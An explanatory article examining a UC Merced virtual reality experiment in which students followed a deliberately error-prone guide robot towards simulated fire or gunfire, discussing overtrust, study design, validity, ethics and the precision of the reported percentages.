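# The UC Merced virtual reality study of people who followed a mistaken robot into danger

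## What the study reported and the ideas needed to understand it

The UC Merced study is a virtual reality experiment on whether people in an emergency will follow a robot that has already led them the wrong way. Researchers at the University of California, Merced, published it in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*, and the press reported on it in early December 2026. About 300 university students toured a simulated building with a guide robot, which took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. Then a fire broke out or a gunman began shooting, and the robot told the students to follow it. Of those it called, 59% followed it past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or the shots.

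These details come from *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, a report by the Korean journalist 홍 (Hong, 2026) for the news site Insight. The Turlock Journal, a newspaper near the university, reported the same result, rounded to "nearly three out of five", in *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*.

The 59% figure needs explaining because the students had just watched the robot get lost, and because they had to walk past somewhere safe to reach the danger. Without those two facts, the figure would mean little, since following a guide through an unfamiliar building is normally sensible.

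### What "AI robot" means here

The robot was a character in a simulation, and the researchers planned its failures. Turlock Journal calls it "an AI robot", which could suggest that a real navigation system failed during a test. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, a 2023 workshop paper by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the experiment that had a gunman but no fire. The researchers wrote two obvious navigation errors into the tour to show participants that the robot was fallible. Once the shooting started, the robot gave a series of bad recommendations, and finally tried to lead the participant to a distant exit near the gunman.

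The 59% figure describes how people behaved, not how often any existing robot makes mistakes. Better navigation software would not have changed it, because the researchers needed the robot to be wrong.

The students did have some reason to think of the robot as a machine making its own decisions. In the 2023 version, a physical robot met each participant in the laboratory and explained the task, and a digital double of it then appeared inside the headset. The robot also claimed that its software was separate from the program that chose the buildings and events. This claim was an important part of the cover story because participants who thought the robot was part of the game program might obey it just to keep the game going. If they thought it was a separate agent touring the same building, they had to consider that it might not know the way.

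It is less clear whether a language model generated the robot's speech. In *How I AI*, a profile of the laboratory, UC Merced says that researchers there script their robots to interact using models "like ChatGPT-4", but it does not link this to any particular experiment. Holbrook and colleagues mention no language model in 2023, and they quote one of the robot's emergency lines: "There is an emergency, I will power down." 홍 likewise quotes a single call from the 2026 version, roughly "This is an emergency. Please follow me." Participants in the same group most likely heard the same fixed words at the decisive moment, whatever produced the robot's talk on the tour. Fixed wording lets researchers separate the effect of the robot's appearance from the effect of a persuasive phrase, but it cannot show how people would respond to a guide that argues back or answers their questions.

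### Trust, following and overtrust

The experiment belongs to human-robot interaction research, a field between engineering and psychology that studies how people perceive robots, work with them and react to what they do. Researchers ask people what they think of a robot and also observe how they behave around it. People's answers may not match their behavior, and much of the argument over this study is about that mismatch.

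Trust here means a belief that the robot is right, or at least that relying on it will do no great harm. Following is the act of going where the robot leads when a safer choice is available, and a computer can record it without any information about the person's state of mind. Holbrook and colleagues collected data on both. Participants rated on seven-point scales how likable, intelligent and alive the robot seemed, and said afterwards how willing they would be to trust it in future. But the team measured overtrust by the extent to which people followed the robot's bad recommendations.

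The researchers preferred to measure behaviour because people asked to imagine an emergency may be poor judges of how they would act with a window shattering beside them. Still, different states of mind can produce the same behaviour. One student may follow the robot because they believe it knows a better exit, while another may follow it with no view about the robot and no plan of their own. Only the first trusts the robot in the ordinary sense. Colin Holbrook, who runs the laboratory, told UC Merced that the team also wants to understand cases in which people stop feeling personally responsible because the robot is "in charge". According to 홍, the researchers behind the 2026 study think that severe stress narrows people's attention and strengthens an instinct to lean on others. The 59% is the rate at which people followed the robot, and inferring what they believed requires a further argument.

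The team takes its definition of overtrust from earlier work by Nayyar and Alan Wagner, an engineer who has collaborated with Holbrook on this research. Under this definition, a person overtrusts a robot when they underestimate the harm that could come from following its recommendation, the probability that the recommendation is faulty, or both.

Let *p* be the probability that the robot's recommendation is faulty, and *h* the harm that would result from following a faulty one. The person in the building has only estimates of these, *p′* and *h′*. Overtrust means that *p′* < *p*, or *h′* < *h*, or both. If people weigh risk roughly as probability times harm, the risk they perceive is *p′h′* and the risk they run is *ph*. Suppose a robot is wrong half the time and someone thinks it is wrong one time in twenty. That person perceives a tenth of the real risk, even if they correctly judge the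 harm a fire can do.

Under the formal definition, a person can overtrust a robot without following it, and can follow it without overtrusting it. Someone can badly underestimate *p* and still leave by the nearest exit because everybody else is. Someone else can judge both quantities about right and follow the robot in a panic. Wagner has also used the word more loosely. In the abstract of a University of Notre Dame talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, overtrusting robots means relying on them when one should not. This definition describes behaviour, and it fits what the experiments measure rather better than the formal one does.

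The other is that *p* depends on what information is used to estimate it. The designers had decided that the robot would lead people wrong in the emergency, so for them the probability of a faulty recommendation was 1. Participants could not know that, and it would be unfair to count them as overtrusting merely because the robot turned out to be wrong. It is fairer to judge them by the evidence they had. They had seen the robot make two wrong turns on a short tour. In the 2023 version they could also see simulated bystanders escaping through nearby exits, and the robot had told them beforehand that they could leave through any exit they saw. On that evidence, following the robot looks like a mistake, though a participant who remembered all the turns it got right might have disputed how serious the mistake was.

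Undertrust is the opposite error, in which a person ignores a robot whose advice is good. For example, a robot might direct people away from a smoke-filled stairwell, and they might head for it anyway because they use it every day. This was the more natural worry when the research started. In 2016 the Georgia Tech Research Institute, where Wagner then worked, announced an experiment to test whether people in a burning building would trust a rescue robot at all. The researchers were surprised when their volunteers followed even a robot that had performed badly. Holbrook told UC Merced that nearly all studies look for ways to raise people's trust in robots, whereas his own results suggest that people may already trust them too much.

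Undertrust matters for interpreting the 2026 result because the experiment, as 홍 describes it, had no condition in which the robot led people to safety. It can show how many people follow bad directions, but not how many of those who refused would also have refused good ones. Making everyone warier of robots would lower the 59% figure, but might still get people killed when the robot was right.

### Why the participants were in separate groups

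To show that a robot caused people to walk towards danger, researchers need to know what people would have done without it. The experiment therefore gave each group of participants a different version of the same emergency. Holbrook and colleagues used three groups in the 2023 design. One had a humanoid robot, meaning a robot with a humanlike body, and another had a less humanlike robot. In the third, called the powered-down group, the robot announced the emergency and switched itself off, leaving people to decide for themselves. The 2026 study kept these comparisons. Hong reports that every participant fled or hid when the robot shut down.

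Each person goes through only one version, because the gunman would not surprise them a second time. The groups therefore contain different people, so it matters how researchers assign them. The standard method is random assignment, in which chance alone decides which robot each person meets. With enough participants, the groups will then be about equal in bravery, experience with video games and fondness for robots, and any sizeable difference in what they do is probably due to the robot. The 2023 paper calls its groups "between-subjects", meaning that each person belongs to only one, but does not describe how the team assigned people to them.

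Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about the things that researchers assign. They can choose at random whether a student gets a humanoid or a plainer machine, but not how much the student already likes robots. 홍 reports that participants who already felt warmly towards robots were more likely to follow one into danger. This is a correlation, and some third trait, such as a general readiness to go along with others, could cause both the warmth and the following.

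### How the research began

홍 credits the 2026 study to a UC Merced research team without naming its members. The design is strong evidence that the team was from Holbrook's laboratory, which had described the same two wrong turns, two kinds of robot and powered-down group by 2023.

UC Merced gives Holbrook's background as evolutionary anthropology, cultural psychology and social psychology, and he says that for the first part of his career he worked on human decision making and had nothing to do with AI. Then he began attending research briefings funded by the US Air Force, which dealt more with computers and robots each year. He finally changed direction because of a plan for swarms of autonomous drones with a human operator "in the loop", meaning that a person would keep some part in the decisions. "If you know anything about psychology," he said, "that's frightening." The operator is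 a safeguard only if they will overrule the machines when the machines are wrong, and Holbrook thought that the people discussing these plans understood too little about when humans do that.

One line of his work addressed the military case directly. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants sort images of enemy combatants from images of civilians under uncertainty, with a robot offering its opinion. The robot's advice was random. About two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds when it disagreed with them, according to the university's release, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), although the researchers had told them that its abilities were limited and its advice could be wrong. Participants were not in simulated danger and did not have to walk anywhere. So people also defer to unreliable robots outside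 burning buildings, though danger may well make the tendency stronger.

The evacuation work came from Wagner, now an associate professor of aerospace engineering at Pennsylvania State University and an affiliate of its Rock Ethics Institute. His earlier experiments put volunteers in real rooms with real robots. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues from both universities announced the joint project in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022). By 2023 the team also included Gale Lucas of the University of Southern California.

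The US military has paid for much of this research. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research partly sponsored the 2016 experiment, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge support from the same office and the Army Research Office for the 2023 version of the simulation. Hong names no funder for the 2026 study. The same grants may well have covered it, since it grew out of the same simulation, but the documented funding is for the earlier work. In 2023, the team said it aimed to find out what produces overtrust and then reduce it through training and robot design.

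Holbrook and colleagues moved to virtual reality mostly for practical reasons. A convincing sham emergency in a real building needs a robot that can find its way around, smoke machines and alarms that go off without warning, and a plan that an ethics board will approve and that will not get a frightened volunteer hurt. They think these difficulties have kept other researchers from studying the subject. Using a headset removes most of the difficulties and makes it possible to simulate a gunman, but the findings then depend on whether people in a headset behave as they would in a real fire.

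## How the virtual emergency worked and whether people act in it as they would in a real one

The simulation took each participant from a copy of the laboratory through one calm building and into a second, where the emergency broke out. Holbrook and colleagues give the fullest account of a session, describing the shooting version as it stood in 2023. Wagner and colleagues described both a shooting and a fire in 2022. 홍 confirms that the 2026 study kept the main steps and adds a few details that appear in neither paper. The two papers are therefore a good guide to the order of events in 2026, but less reliable for details such as the robot's exact route.

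### From the laboratory to the second building

In 2023 a researcher briefed the participant, and a physical robot then explained the task. The cover story was that participants would tour possible new campus buildings with a robot guide and give feedback on them, which gave them a reason to walk around with a robot without making them think about emergencies. In the 2022 version the robot also asked yes-or-no questions, which participants answered into a clip-on microphone. Wagner and colleagues meant this exchange to show that the robot was competent, so it had probably made a decent first impression before it got lost.

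The participant sat in a swivel chair and put on a headset and shoe attachments that turned sliding movements of the feet into walking or running. The headset first showed the room they were sitting in, with the same furniture and equipment, and the robot in its real position. By 2026, according to 홍, the copy included a red stapler from a desk in the real laboratory.

Next, the eye tracker was calibrated and the participant practiced walking for about a minute. The robot then sent them to an elevator in a part of the laboratory they had never seen in reality. The elevator was invented, but for all the participant knew, it might have been real. They pressed the button and went to tour the first building. Holbrook and colleagues wanted the virtual world to feel continuous with the real one, and this is a good way to do it because the participant never jumps from a real place to an obviously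 imaginary one.

The first building had classrooms, offices and simulated students who chatted in a lounge or walked the halls. The robot led a tour for a few minutes and then told the participant that they could go anywhere and handle anything they found. The participant explored for two minutes while the robot followed. The robot also explained that any exit they could see would take them back to the elevator. Before leaving, the participant used a tablet on a virtual kiosk to rate the building, the robot and how immersed they felt, and the hand controllers vibrated slightly whenever they touched the screen. The robot then asked the participant to lead the way out by whichever exit they liked. By then about five minutes had passed without incident, which the researchers hoped was long enough for people to settle into the evaluation task and stop expecting trouble.

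The second building also looked like an ordinary university building, but this time the robot took two wrong turns. In the 2022 version, it wandered for a while as if lost before finding the room with the next tablet. There the participant answered the same questions again, and a few seconds later the emergency began. After getting out, the participant gave a third round of ratings in the elevator.

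People rated the robot for the second time after its errors but before anything frightening had happened, so comparing these ratings with the first ones gives an idea of how much the errors lowered their opinion of it. If someone rated the robot as less intelligent the second time and then followed it anyway, it would be hard to argue that they hadn't noticed its mistakes.

### The shooting and the fire

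The shooting began with gunshots and screams. Simulated students ran past in panic, and the gunman killed one of them in front of the participant. A floor-to-ceiling window shattered and sprayed the participant with glass. A large whiteboard in the room was a good hiding place for anyone who did not want to risk the hallway.

The robot gave its bad advice in stages. In the 2022 version, it led the participant to a room to hide. If they stayed there for a minute, it asked them to peek out of the door while they could still hear shots and screaming. Once they were in the hallway, the robot made another mistake, stopping at the far end and turning back to where the gunman had been. In the 2023 version, the robot also advised hiding first, then directed the participant to the distant exit near the gunman. The emergency ended when the participant got out of the building or had hidden for five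 minutes.

The robot's advice got worse as the emergency went on, so the danger of following it depended on how far a participant went along with it. Hiding, as the robot first suggested, can be sensible when a gunman is in the hallway, but then walking past open exits towards the shooting was a far worse choice. The press reports of the 2026 result concern the more dangerous choices, in which participants passed an exit or hiding place and headed for the flames or the shots.

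The 2023 paper does not include a fire scenario, so the details of the fire come from accounts from 2022 and 2026. In the version by Wagner and colleagues, a fast-growing fire filled the building with smoke, bystanders collapsed, and the robot led the participant away from clearly marked exits. For the 2026 study, 홍 describes a device worn around the neck that gave off a smell of smoke, and a heater that blew warm air. In the shooting scenario, participants heard breaking glass and screams that the researchers had recorded themselves. A picture in the Turlock Journal shows the fire scenario from the participant's point of view, with the robot leading the way through the burning building.

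A headset replaces what people see and hear, but they still breathe the cool, clean air of a laboratory and can tell that nothing is burning. The smell of smoke and the warmth fix this problem. There is no equally simple way to simulate the threat of a bullet, so the fire may well have been the more convincing of the two emergencies, although the shooting was probably more shocking.

Afterwards the participant returned to the virtual laboratory, took off the headset and filled in the final questionnaires. In the 2022 version, the physical robot greeted them, said it was glad they were okay, and switched itself off. A researcher then explained the experiment's real purpose.

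### The three groups, and what is known about the 2026 version

The groups differed in how the participant's robot looked and what it did once the emergency began. In the 2022 and 2023 versions, the humanoid robot was RoboThespian, a commercial machine with a face, arms and a torso. The less humanlike robot in 2022 was Emergie, which Wagner and colleagues had made by attaching arms to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot common in research. It is less clear which robots the students met in 2026, because 홍 doesn't name the models and UC Merced says the laboratory also works with a newer humanoid called Ameca and with dog-shaped and tank-like machines. Two robots that look this different will also differ in size and manner, so exactly which ones the team used matters for the comparison.

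People in the powered-down group took the same tour and saw the same two errors, so their experience differed only once the emergency began. They are a better comparison than people who had never encountered a robot, because any effect of touring a building with a robot, such as paying less attention to the route, is present in all three groups.

The press reports confirm some parts of the procedure for 2026 and are silent on others:

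| Part of the session | Method papers | Press reports on the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with a physical robot | 2022 and 2023 | No mention |
| Virtual copy of the laboratory | 2022 and 2023 | Confirmed, down to the stapler |
| Two minutes of free exploration | 2023 | No mention |
| Permission to use any exit | 2022 and 2023 | No mention |
| Two navigation errors | 2022 and 2023 | Confirmed, with the robot's admission |
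| Shooting | 2022 and 2023 | Confirmed, with screams and breaking glass |
| Fire | 2022 | Confirmed, with a smell of smoke and warm air |
| Humanoid and less humanlike robots | 2022 and 2023 | Confirmed, without the models |
| Powered-down group | 2023 | Confirmed |
| Repeated ratings and final questionnaires | 2022 and 2023 | No mention |

The most important unknowns are whether the team kept the free exploration and the permission to use any exit, because the researchers' answer to the most obvious objection depends on them. The team very probably kept both, because it kept the other main features of the design and dropping these two would have weakened the experiment for no gain.

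### Did people follow because they thought they were supposed to?

People who take part in experiments usually want to help, and they often act on hints about what the researcher wants without being asked. Psychologists call these hints demand characteristics. Most of the hints in this experiment suggested to participants that they should follow the robot. They had come to tour buildings with a robot guide, it had led them for most of the session, and in the emergency it asked them to come with it. A student could reasonably have concluded that following the robot was the task.

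Researchers had the same worry about a staged fire at Georgia Tech in 2016. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they considered whether participants had known they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or believed they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

The free exploration addresses the possibility that participants followed the robot because they thought they had to, and Holbrook and colleagues call this step "critical" for that reason. The robot told participants that they were free to leave it, and they then practised doing so. They spent two minutes walking wherever they pleased with the robot behind them, then left the building by an exit they chose, and the simulation carried on as normal. This practice probably did more than the instruction, which is easy to forget when a window shatters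 next to you.

The permission to leave does less to rule out the other possibilities. A person can know they are allowed to leave and still think the researcher would prefer them to stay with the robot. The permission also came from the robot, so when the robot later told participants to follow it, they might have taken this as a new instruction that replaced the old one. A participant could also have followed the robot out of politeness, whatever the rules allowed.

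Some of this politeness should arguably count as a finding. If people go along with a robot because it feels rude to walk off while it is talking to them, they might do the same in a real building, at least until the danger was unmistakable. But the wish to please an experimenter would affect them only in an experiment, and a recording of where people walked cannot show whether they were trying to please the robot or the experimenter.

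Everybody in the powered-down group fled or hid, which the paper presents as evidence that the students were not treating the emergency as a joke. That seems right, because if boredom or curiosity had sent people towards the gunman, some of this group should have gone that way too. But the result does much less to rule out demand characteristics, since a cooperative participant would also run from a gunman if nobody asked for anything else. The groups with an active robot had both a robot beside them and a request about where to go, so comparing them with the powered-down group cannot show which of the two made the difference.

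One more group could separate them. Its members would see the robot switch off and then hear the same request from a loudspeaker, "Please follow the lights," with a row of lights leading to the same dangerous place. If they obeyed the lights as often as others obeyed the robot, the robot itself would have had little effect on the outcome. Neither the method papers nor the press reports mention such a group.

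A general wish to please the experimenter would not easily explain why people followed one kind of robot more often than the other. Both robots made the same request after the same tour, so such a wish should have raised the rate of following by about as much in each group. The objection is therefore much stronger against the overall rate than against the effect of a humanlike body.

Holbrook and colleagues were also working on a more drastic solution, a full-body suit that electrically stimulates the muscles and skin through 90 channels, so that an injury in the simulation would cause real pain. The suit was meant partly to make the experience more vivid, but it would also give participants a selfish reason to avoid the gunman. Someone who was following the robot only to be obliging would probably stop if it was going to hurt. The paper on the 2026 study does not mention the suit, so its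 participants probably risked being frightened but not hurt.

### Evidence that virtual evacuations resemble physical ones

Even if the participants followed the robot of their own accord, they might have behaved differently in a real fire. Psychologists use the term ecological validity for how closely behaviour in an experiment matches behaviour in the setting the experiment represents.

There is fairly good evidence that people's ordinary movement in virtual reality resembles their movement in real life. In *Crowd Behaviour during High-Stress Evacuations in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (2016), researchers used virtual reality to repeat a real-life experiment in which two pedestrians had to get past each other in a narrow corridor. People in the virtual corridor took similarly shaped paths and chose sides in a similar way. However, they seemed to flow out more slowly than people in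 a larger collection of real-life data, and the researchers could not directly compare the proportions passing on each side because the real pedestrians were in France and the virtual ones in Switzerland. They concluded that the trends were similar enough for virtual environments to stand in for real ones.

*Use of immersive virtual reality-based experiments to study tactical decision-making* (2023) also summarises the wider literature favourably. It describes people's responses in virtual reality as "similar" to those in real-world experiments where emotion is not involved, but describes emotional responses only as "adequate" to the situation. It is encouraging that people feel something like fear when they should, but researchers studying panic need to know how much fear they feel.

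The most relevant evidence comes from *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*. It describes a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data. They repeated an earlier evacuation experiment from a physical building in a matching virtual one. In both places, participants followed a robot to a location and began reading an article. While they were reading, a fire alarm went off, and the robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although familiar exits were closer. The physical and virtual groups were closely matched in which exit they chose, how long they took to get out, and how much they trusted the robot.

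This is encouraging for the UC Merced study, since the people in the headset were making much the same kind of choice. How encouraging depends partly on the number of participants, because small groups can look alike by chance. Suppose 50 people did the physical version and 50 the virtual one, and half of each group followed the robot. The measured difference would be zero, but its 95% confidence interval would extend about 20 percentage points in either direction, so the result would be compatible with a true gap of 15 points between virtual and physical behaviour. Physical experiments of this kind are seldom large. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm around 112 unsuspecting people and had a robot offer to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The procedure closely resembles the one in the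 virtual comparison, and the 112 people were divided among several conditions.

The second part of the validation study examined how people walked. The researchers used data from virtual reality to build motion models, which predict mathematically where an evacuee will be next, and compared the predictions with people's movements in the physical building. The mean error was 0.42 centimetres. An earlier paper, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), built such models from video of 14 people in physical evacuations, and checked them by repeatedly fitting them to part of the data and testing them on the rest.

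An error of less than half a centimetre is easier to achieve if a model predicts only a fraction of a second ahead, since a walking person cannot get far in that time. The models show that people who are following a robot move in the same way in both environments, but not whether they would decide to follow it towards a fire. The figures for exit choice are much more informative about that decision than the figures for movement.

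### Why a fire alarm is a weaker test than flames or gunfire

A fire alarm in a quiet building frightens few people, because most of us have heard many alarms and seen very few fires, so we tend to assume it is a drill or a false alarm. The robot's advice in the validation study was also fairly harmless, since following it meant a longer walk to an unfamiliar door. In the UC Merced study, the robot led people towards flames they could see or shots they could hear, so they had to disregard strong evidence that it was wrong in order to follow it.

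A further reason to be careful is that people's behavior in a headset should be closest to their real behavior when there is little to fear. People who hear an alarm but see no smoke will be fairly calm in either a physical building or a virtual copy of it. A gunman in the hallway could kill someone in a physical building, but someone in a headset knows at some level that they are sitting on a swivel chair.

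The validation study supports the claim that, when the threat is small, about the same share of people follow a mistaken robot in virtual reality as in reality. The UC Merced study measured the share who followed one in virtual reality when the threat was large. Anyone using that result to plan for real fires has to assume that the two shares stay close as the threat grows, and they might not. Real terror could make people cling to any guide that seemed to have a plan, in which case the simulation understated the problem, or it could make them run for the nearest door, in which case the simulation overstated it.

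The physical version was also an experiment. Its participants had agreed to take part in research, they were in a building with researchers and a robot, and some may have guessed that the alarm was fake. The close match between the physical and virtual results suggests that the headset itself distorts behaviour very little. Taking part in an experiment could also distort behaviour, but the comparison cannot reveal this because both groups would be affected alike.

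One way to narrow the gap is to measure how frightened people are. Awada, Zhu and Becerik-Gerber (2021), in *An integrated emotional and physiological assessment for VR-based active shooter incident experiments*, argue that a virtual shooting is useful for training and research only if it produces the same emotional and bodily responses as live drills and real shootings, and they set out to test whether theirs did. Those responses are easier to compare with a drill than with a real shooting. The simulation that Holbrook and colleagues built can record participants' grip strength and changes in their pupil size, both of which respond to fear. Pupils also shrink in bright light, so the pupil data from the fire would need careful handling. If the most frightened participants followed the robot most often, it would be more plausible that real danger would make people even more likely to follow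 it.

The team recognized in its method papers that people might not act in a virtual emergency as they would in a real one. Wagner and colleagues wrote that fight-or-flight responses occur only when people believe they may be in danger, and they planned to compare their virtual experiments with physical ones. By 2023 Holbrook and colleagues were confident that participants took the virtual shooting seriously and behaved as people had in earlier physical experiments. But those experiments used smoke machines and alarms, and none involved a gunman.

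### How the experiment compares with other virtual robot studies

Researchers across the field have similar doubts. *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler, 2026) reviewed experiments that used virtual reality and related technologies to study social robots, meaning robots that communicate with people or build some kind of relationship with them. Of 6,527 articles from 2015 to April 2025, only 33 met the review's criteria. The reviewers are optimistic about virtual reality in principle and cite evidence that people feel and behave in it much as they do elsewhere, but the 33 studies give less cause for confidence. Researchers in 21 of them acknowledged methodological weaknesses, and many questioned whether their results would transfer to the real world. Technical problems also affected 21 studies, including a narrow field of view, delays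 and uncomfortable equipment.

The UC Merced design is clearly better in some ways than those of most of the 33 reviewed studies. Its participants walked around with the robot and had to decide whether to obey it, whereas participants in 15 of the reviewed studies had no interaction with the robot at all. The main measure was where people went, while the most common source of data in the review was questionnaires. The study also had about 300 participants, so it avoids the problem of small samples found in 14 of the reviewed studies.

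Helgert and colleagues point out that prepared speech gives researchers control but makes a study less realistic, and the robot's emergency lines were almost certainly prepared. They also criticise short tasks and novel equipment, and each student in the UC Merced study spent one short session with a robot they had probably never seen before. Someone who had worked with the same robot for a year would have a much better idea of when to ignore it, but might also have grown fond of it, so it is hard to guess which way their behaviour would change. Wagner and colleagues were planning to bring people back for several sessions, which would be the way to find out.

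The equipment could affect the choice between following and fleeing more directly. The participants had only just learned to walk by sliding their feet, and under pressure they may have found it easier to follow a moving robot than to turn round, look for an exit sign and steer towards it. The controls probably didn't make fleeing too difficult, since the powered-down group managed to find safety with the same equipment. But their awkwardness could still have made following a little more attractive than it would be on foot.

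### The ethics of frightening people

The best test of a robot guide would be a real emergency, but *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes experiments during actual emergencies as "not practical". It also says there is an ethical obligation to evaluate evacuation robots thoroughly before anyone deploys them. If researchers tested the robots only on calm people, no frightened person would rely on one until a real emergency, such as a fire.

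Virtual reality spares participants most of the physical danger of a staged emergency, but not the distress. In the simulated shooting, students watched a gunman kill someone in a building much like those where they went to class. American universities have had real shootings, and a group of 300 students could easily have included some who had lived through one or knew someone who had.

Holbrook and colleagues dealt with this partly through the consent procedure. Research assistants told people beforehand that a program would select events that could happen on a campus, which might include classes, social occasions or life-threatening emergencies. Anyone unwilling to face an emergency could then withdraw. But the robot misled people about the odds by saying that the program chose events at random, when all three groups were going to face the shooting. A nervous student might have agreed because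 an emergency sounded unlikely.

The deception had a scientific purpose, since people who expect a gunman will spend the tour looking for exits. Even the mild warning made the simulation less realistic, because participants then knew that any emergency they met would be part of the program. A more honest warning would have protected the students better but spoiled more of the surprise. The pain suit sharpens this conflict, because an ethics board has most reason to refuse the features that would make the result more convincing. Even the most frightening experiment that researchers can run will therefore probably always differ somewhat from the emergencies they want to understand.

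### Who took part

All of the participants that 홍 describes were university students. Students are easy for campus researchers to recruit, and they suit a simulation set in university buildings. They are also young and mostly healthy, and many of them have played a lot of video games. Games often use a character who walks ahead to show the player where to go, and players who ignore that character usually make no progress. A student used to following such characters might follow a robot more readily in virtual reality than in a real building. Older people with less experience of games might be warier of robots, or they might rely more on a guide because they found the controls confusing.

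The situation was also unusual because each student was in a building they had never visited, with a robot and some simulated strangers. That is a fair model of a hotel guest or a passenger changing planes, but a poor one of an office worker who has used the same staircase for ten years or a parent whose first thought is to find their children. Real evacuees are often with people they know, and a friend shouting "not that way" might quickly persuade them to stop following the robot. Nayyar and colleagues tested people both individually and in groups in their physical experiment, and the virtual study would benefit from doing the same.

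It is unclear whether the students all came from one university. The Turlock Journal calls the study "UC Merced-led", which suggests that other institutions were involved. In 2022, Wagner and colleagues were running experiments at both Merced and Penn State to see whether the two groups of students behaved differently. Including a second campus would show that the result did not depend on one university's students, but not whether it applies to older people or people who have never been to college.

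Given these limits, there is no good reason to expect the overall rate of following, measured among these students in this building, to be the same among hospital patients or factory workers. The differences between the groups will probably generalize better, provided that participants were randomly assigned to robots. Those differences could still be larger or smaller in another population if, for example, older people cared less about whether a robot had a face.

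## What participants did and what the figures show

홍 reports that students followed the humanoid robot into danger at a rate of 69% and the less humanlike robot at a rate of 49%, for an overall rate of 59%. In the powered-down group, everyone escaped or hid.

The overall rate of 59% almost certainly leaves out the powered-down group, which had no working robot to follow. The article gives a total of about 300 students but not the size of each group. If there were three groups of 100, 69 students followed the humanoid robot and 49 followed the other one. Those 118 students are exactly 59% of the 200 whose robot stayed on, but only 39% of all 300. The Turlock Journal's figure of "nearly three out of five participants" is therefore too high if it means everyone who took part. With equal groups, about two in five of all participants followed a robot into danger.

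The two groups with a working robot must also have been about the same size, since the overall rate of 59% is halfway between 49% and 69%. If the humanoid group had been twice as large as the other, the overall rate would have been 62%. Allowing for rounding, the humanoid group made up between 45% and 55% of the students with a working robot. The powered-down group could have been larger or smaller than either, because its size doesn't affect the 59%.

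### Which act counted as following

According to Hong, students counted as following the robot if, after it called them, they went past a safe exit or hiding place and headed towards the flames or gunfire. Taking a few steps after the robot or hiding where it suggested would not have counted.

In its earlier papers, the laboratory treated following as a matter of degree. Wagner and colleagues planned to record whether people followed the robot to an exit or away from one, how long they stayed with it and how quickly they got out. To calculate the percentage who followed, researchers have to decide how far a person must go to count as a follower. For example, a student might walk past one exit behind the robot, hear another shot, turn round and leave. This student counts as a follower if passing one exit is enough, but not if followers must go all the way to the robot's destination, a stricter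 definition that would lower the overall rate. Hong doesn't say where the researchers drew the line for students who changed their minds.

The choice of definition could affect the gap between the robots as well as the overall rate. If students gave up on the plainer robot sooner, a stricter definition would widen the gap. The simulation can track people's movements, so the same recordings could show what share of students passed the first exit, what share passed the next, and what share went all the way, which would be more informative than any single percentage.

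None of the reported figures is a casualty rate. A student who headed towards the gunman might have turned back before reaching him, and 홍 doesn't say how many followers would have been shot or burned.

### Whether the "delayed evacuation" remark refers to the same data

UC Merced's profile of the laboratory mentions a study in which over half of participants "delayed evacuation" because a robot told them to stay, which sounds like the 59% result. The profile also describes fires with heat and a burning smell, simulated shootings, and people being more willing to follow humanoid robots. These details all fit the 2026 experiment.

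But staying put is different from walking towards a fire. The remark better fits an earlier stage of the shooting scenario, when the robot was still advising people to hide. Students who took that advice delayed their evacuation, even if they refused to go any further.

If both figures come from the same sessions, at least as many people should have delayed as later followed the robot towards the shooting, because those who followed it there would normally have hidden with it first. "Over half" could then mean 60% or 80%. The profile doesn't name the study, so the remark could equally come from a pilot or another experiment. The "over half" figure is probably a different measurement from the 59%, possibly from the same project, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It is also weaker evidence of a mistake, because hiding from a gunman can be sensible.

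### How precise the percentages are

A different 300 students would have produced somewhat different percentages. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, meaning the rate they would find if they could test an unlimited number of similar students in the same simulation. For a proportion *p* measured in *n* people, the interval is approximately

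*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This calculation again assumes 100 people in each group. For the overall rate, *p* is 0.59 and *n* is 200, which gives a margin of about 7 percentage points either way.

| Result | Reported figure | Number of people, assuming 100 per group | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed either robot | 59% | 118 of 200 | 52% to 66% |
| Followed the humanoid robot | 69% | 69 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
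| Followed the less humanlike robot | 49% | 49 of 100 | 39% to 59% |
| Gap between the two robots | 20 points | 69 against 49 | 7 to 33 points |
| Escaped or hid after the robot powered down | 100% | 100 of 100 | 97% or higher |

The overall rate is fairly precise. The true rate is very unlikely to be as low as a third, or so high that nearly everyone would follow. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap between the robots. If the robot's appearance made no difference, a gap of 20 points or more would occur only about four times in a thousand.

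The size of the gap is much less certain. A humanlike body would produce one extra follower for every fifteen people at the bottom of the interval, and one for every three at the top. A designer might accept the smaller risk to get a robot that people find easier to understand, but would find the larger one much harder to justify.

The formula doesn't work for the powered-down group, because it gives a margin of zero when *p* is 1. The probability of a perfect score gives a rough lower limit for the true rate instead. If every student had a 97% chance of getting to safety, the probability that all 100 would do so is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true rate as low as about 97%, which would mean that about three people in every hundred walk into danger even when the robot is off.

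These conclusions don't depend much on the assumed group sizes. If there were 75 students with each robot and 150 in the powered-down group, the interval for the gap would be about 5 to 35 points. If there were 120 with each robot and 60 in the powered-down group, it would be about 8 to 32 points. In that second case, the perfect score would be compatible with a true rate of about 95%.

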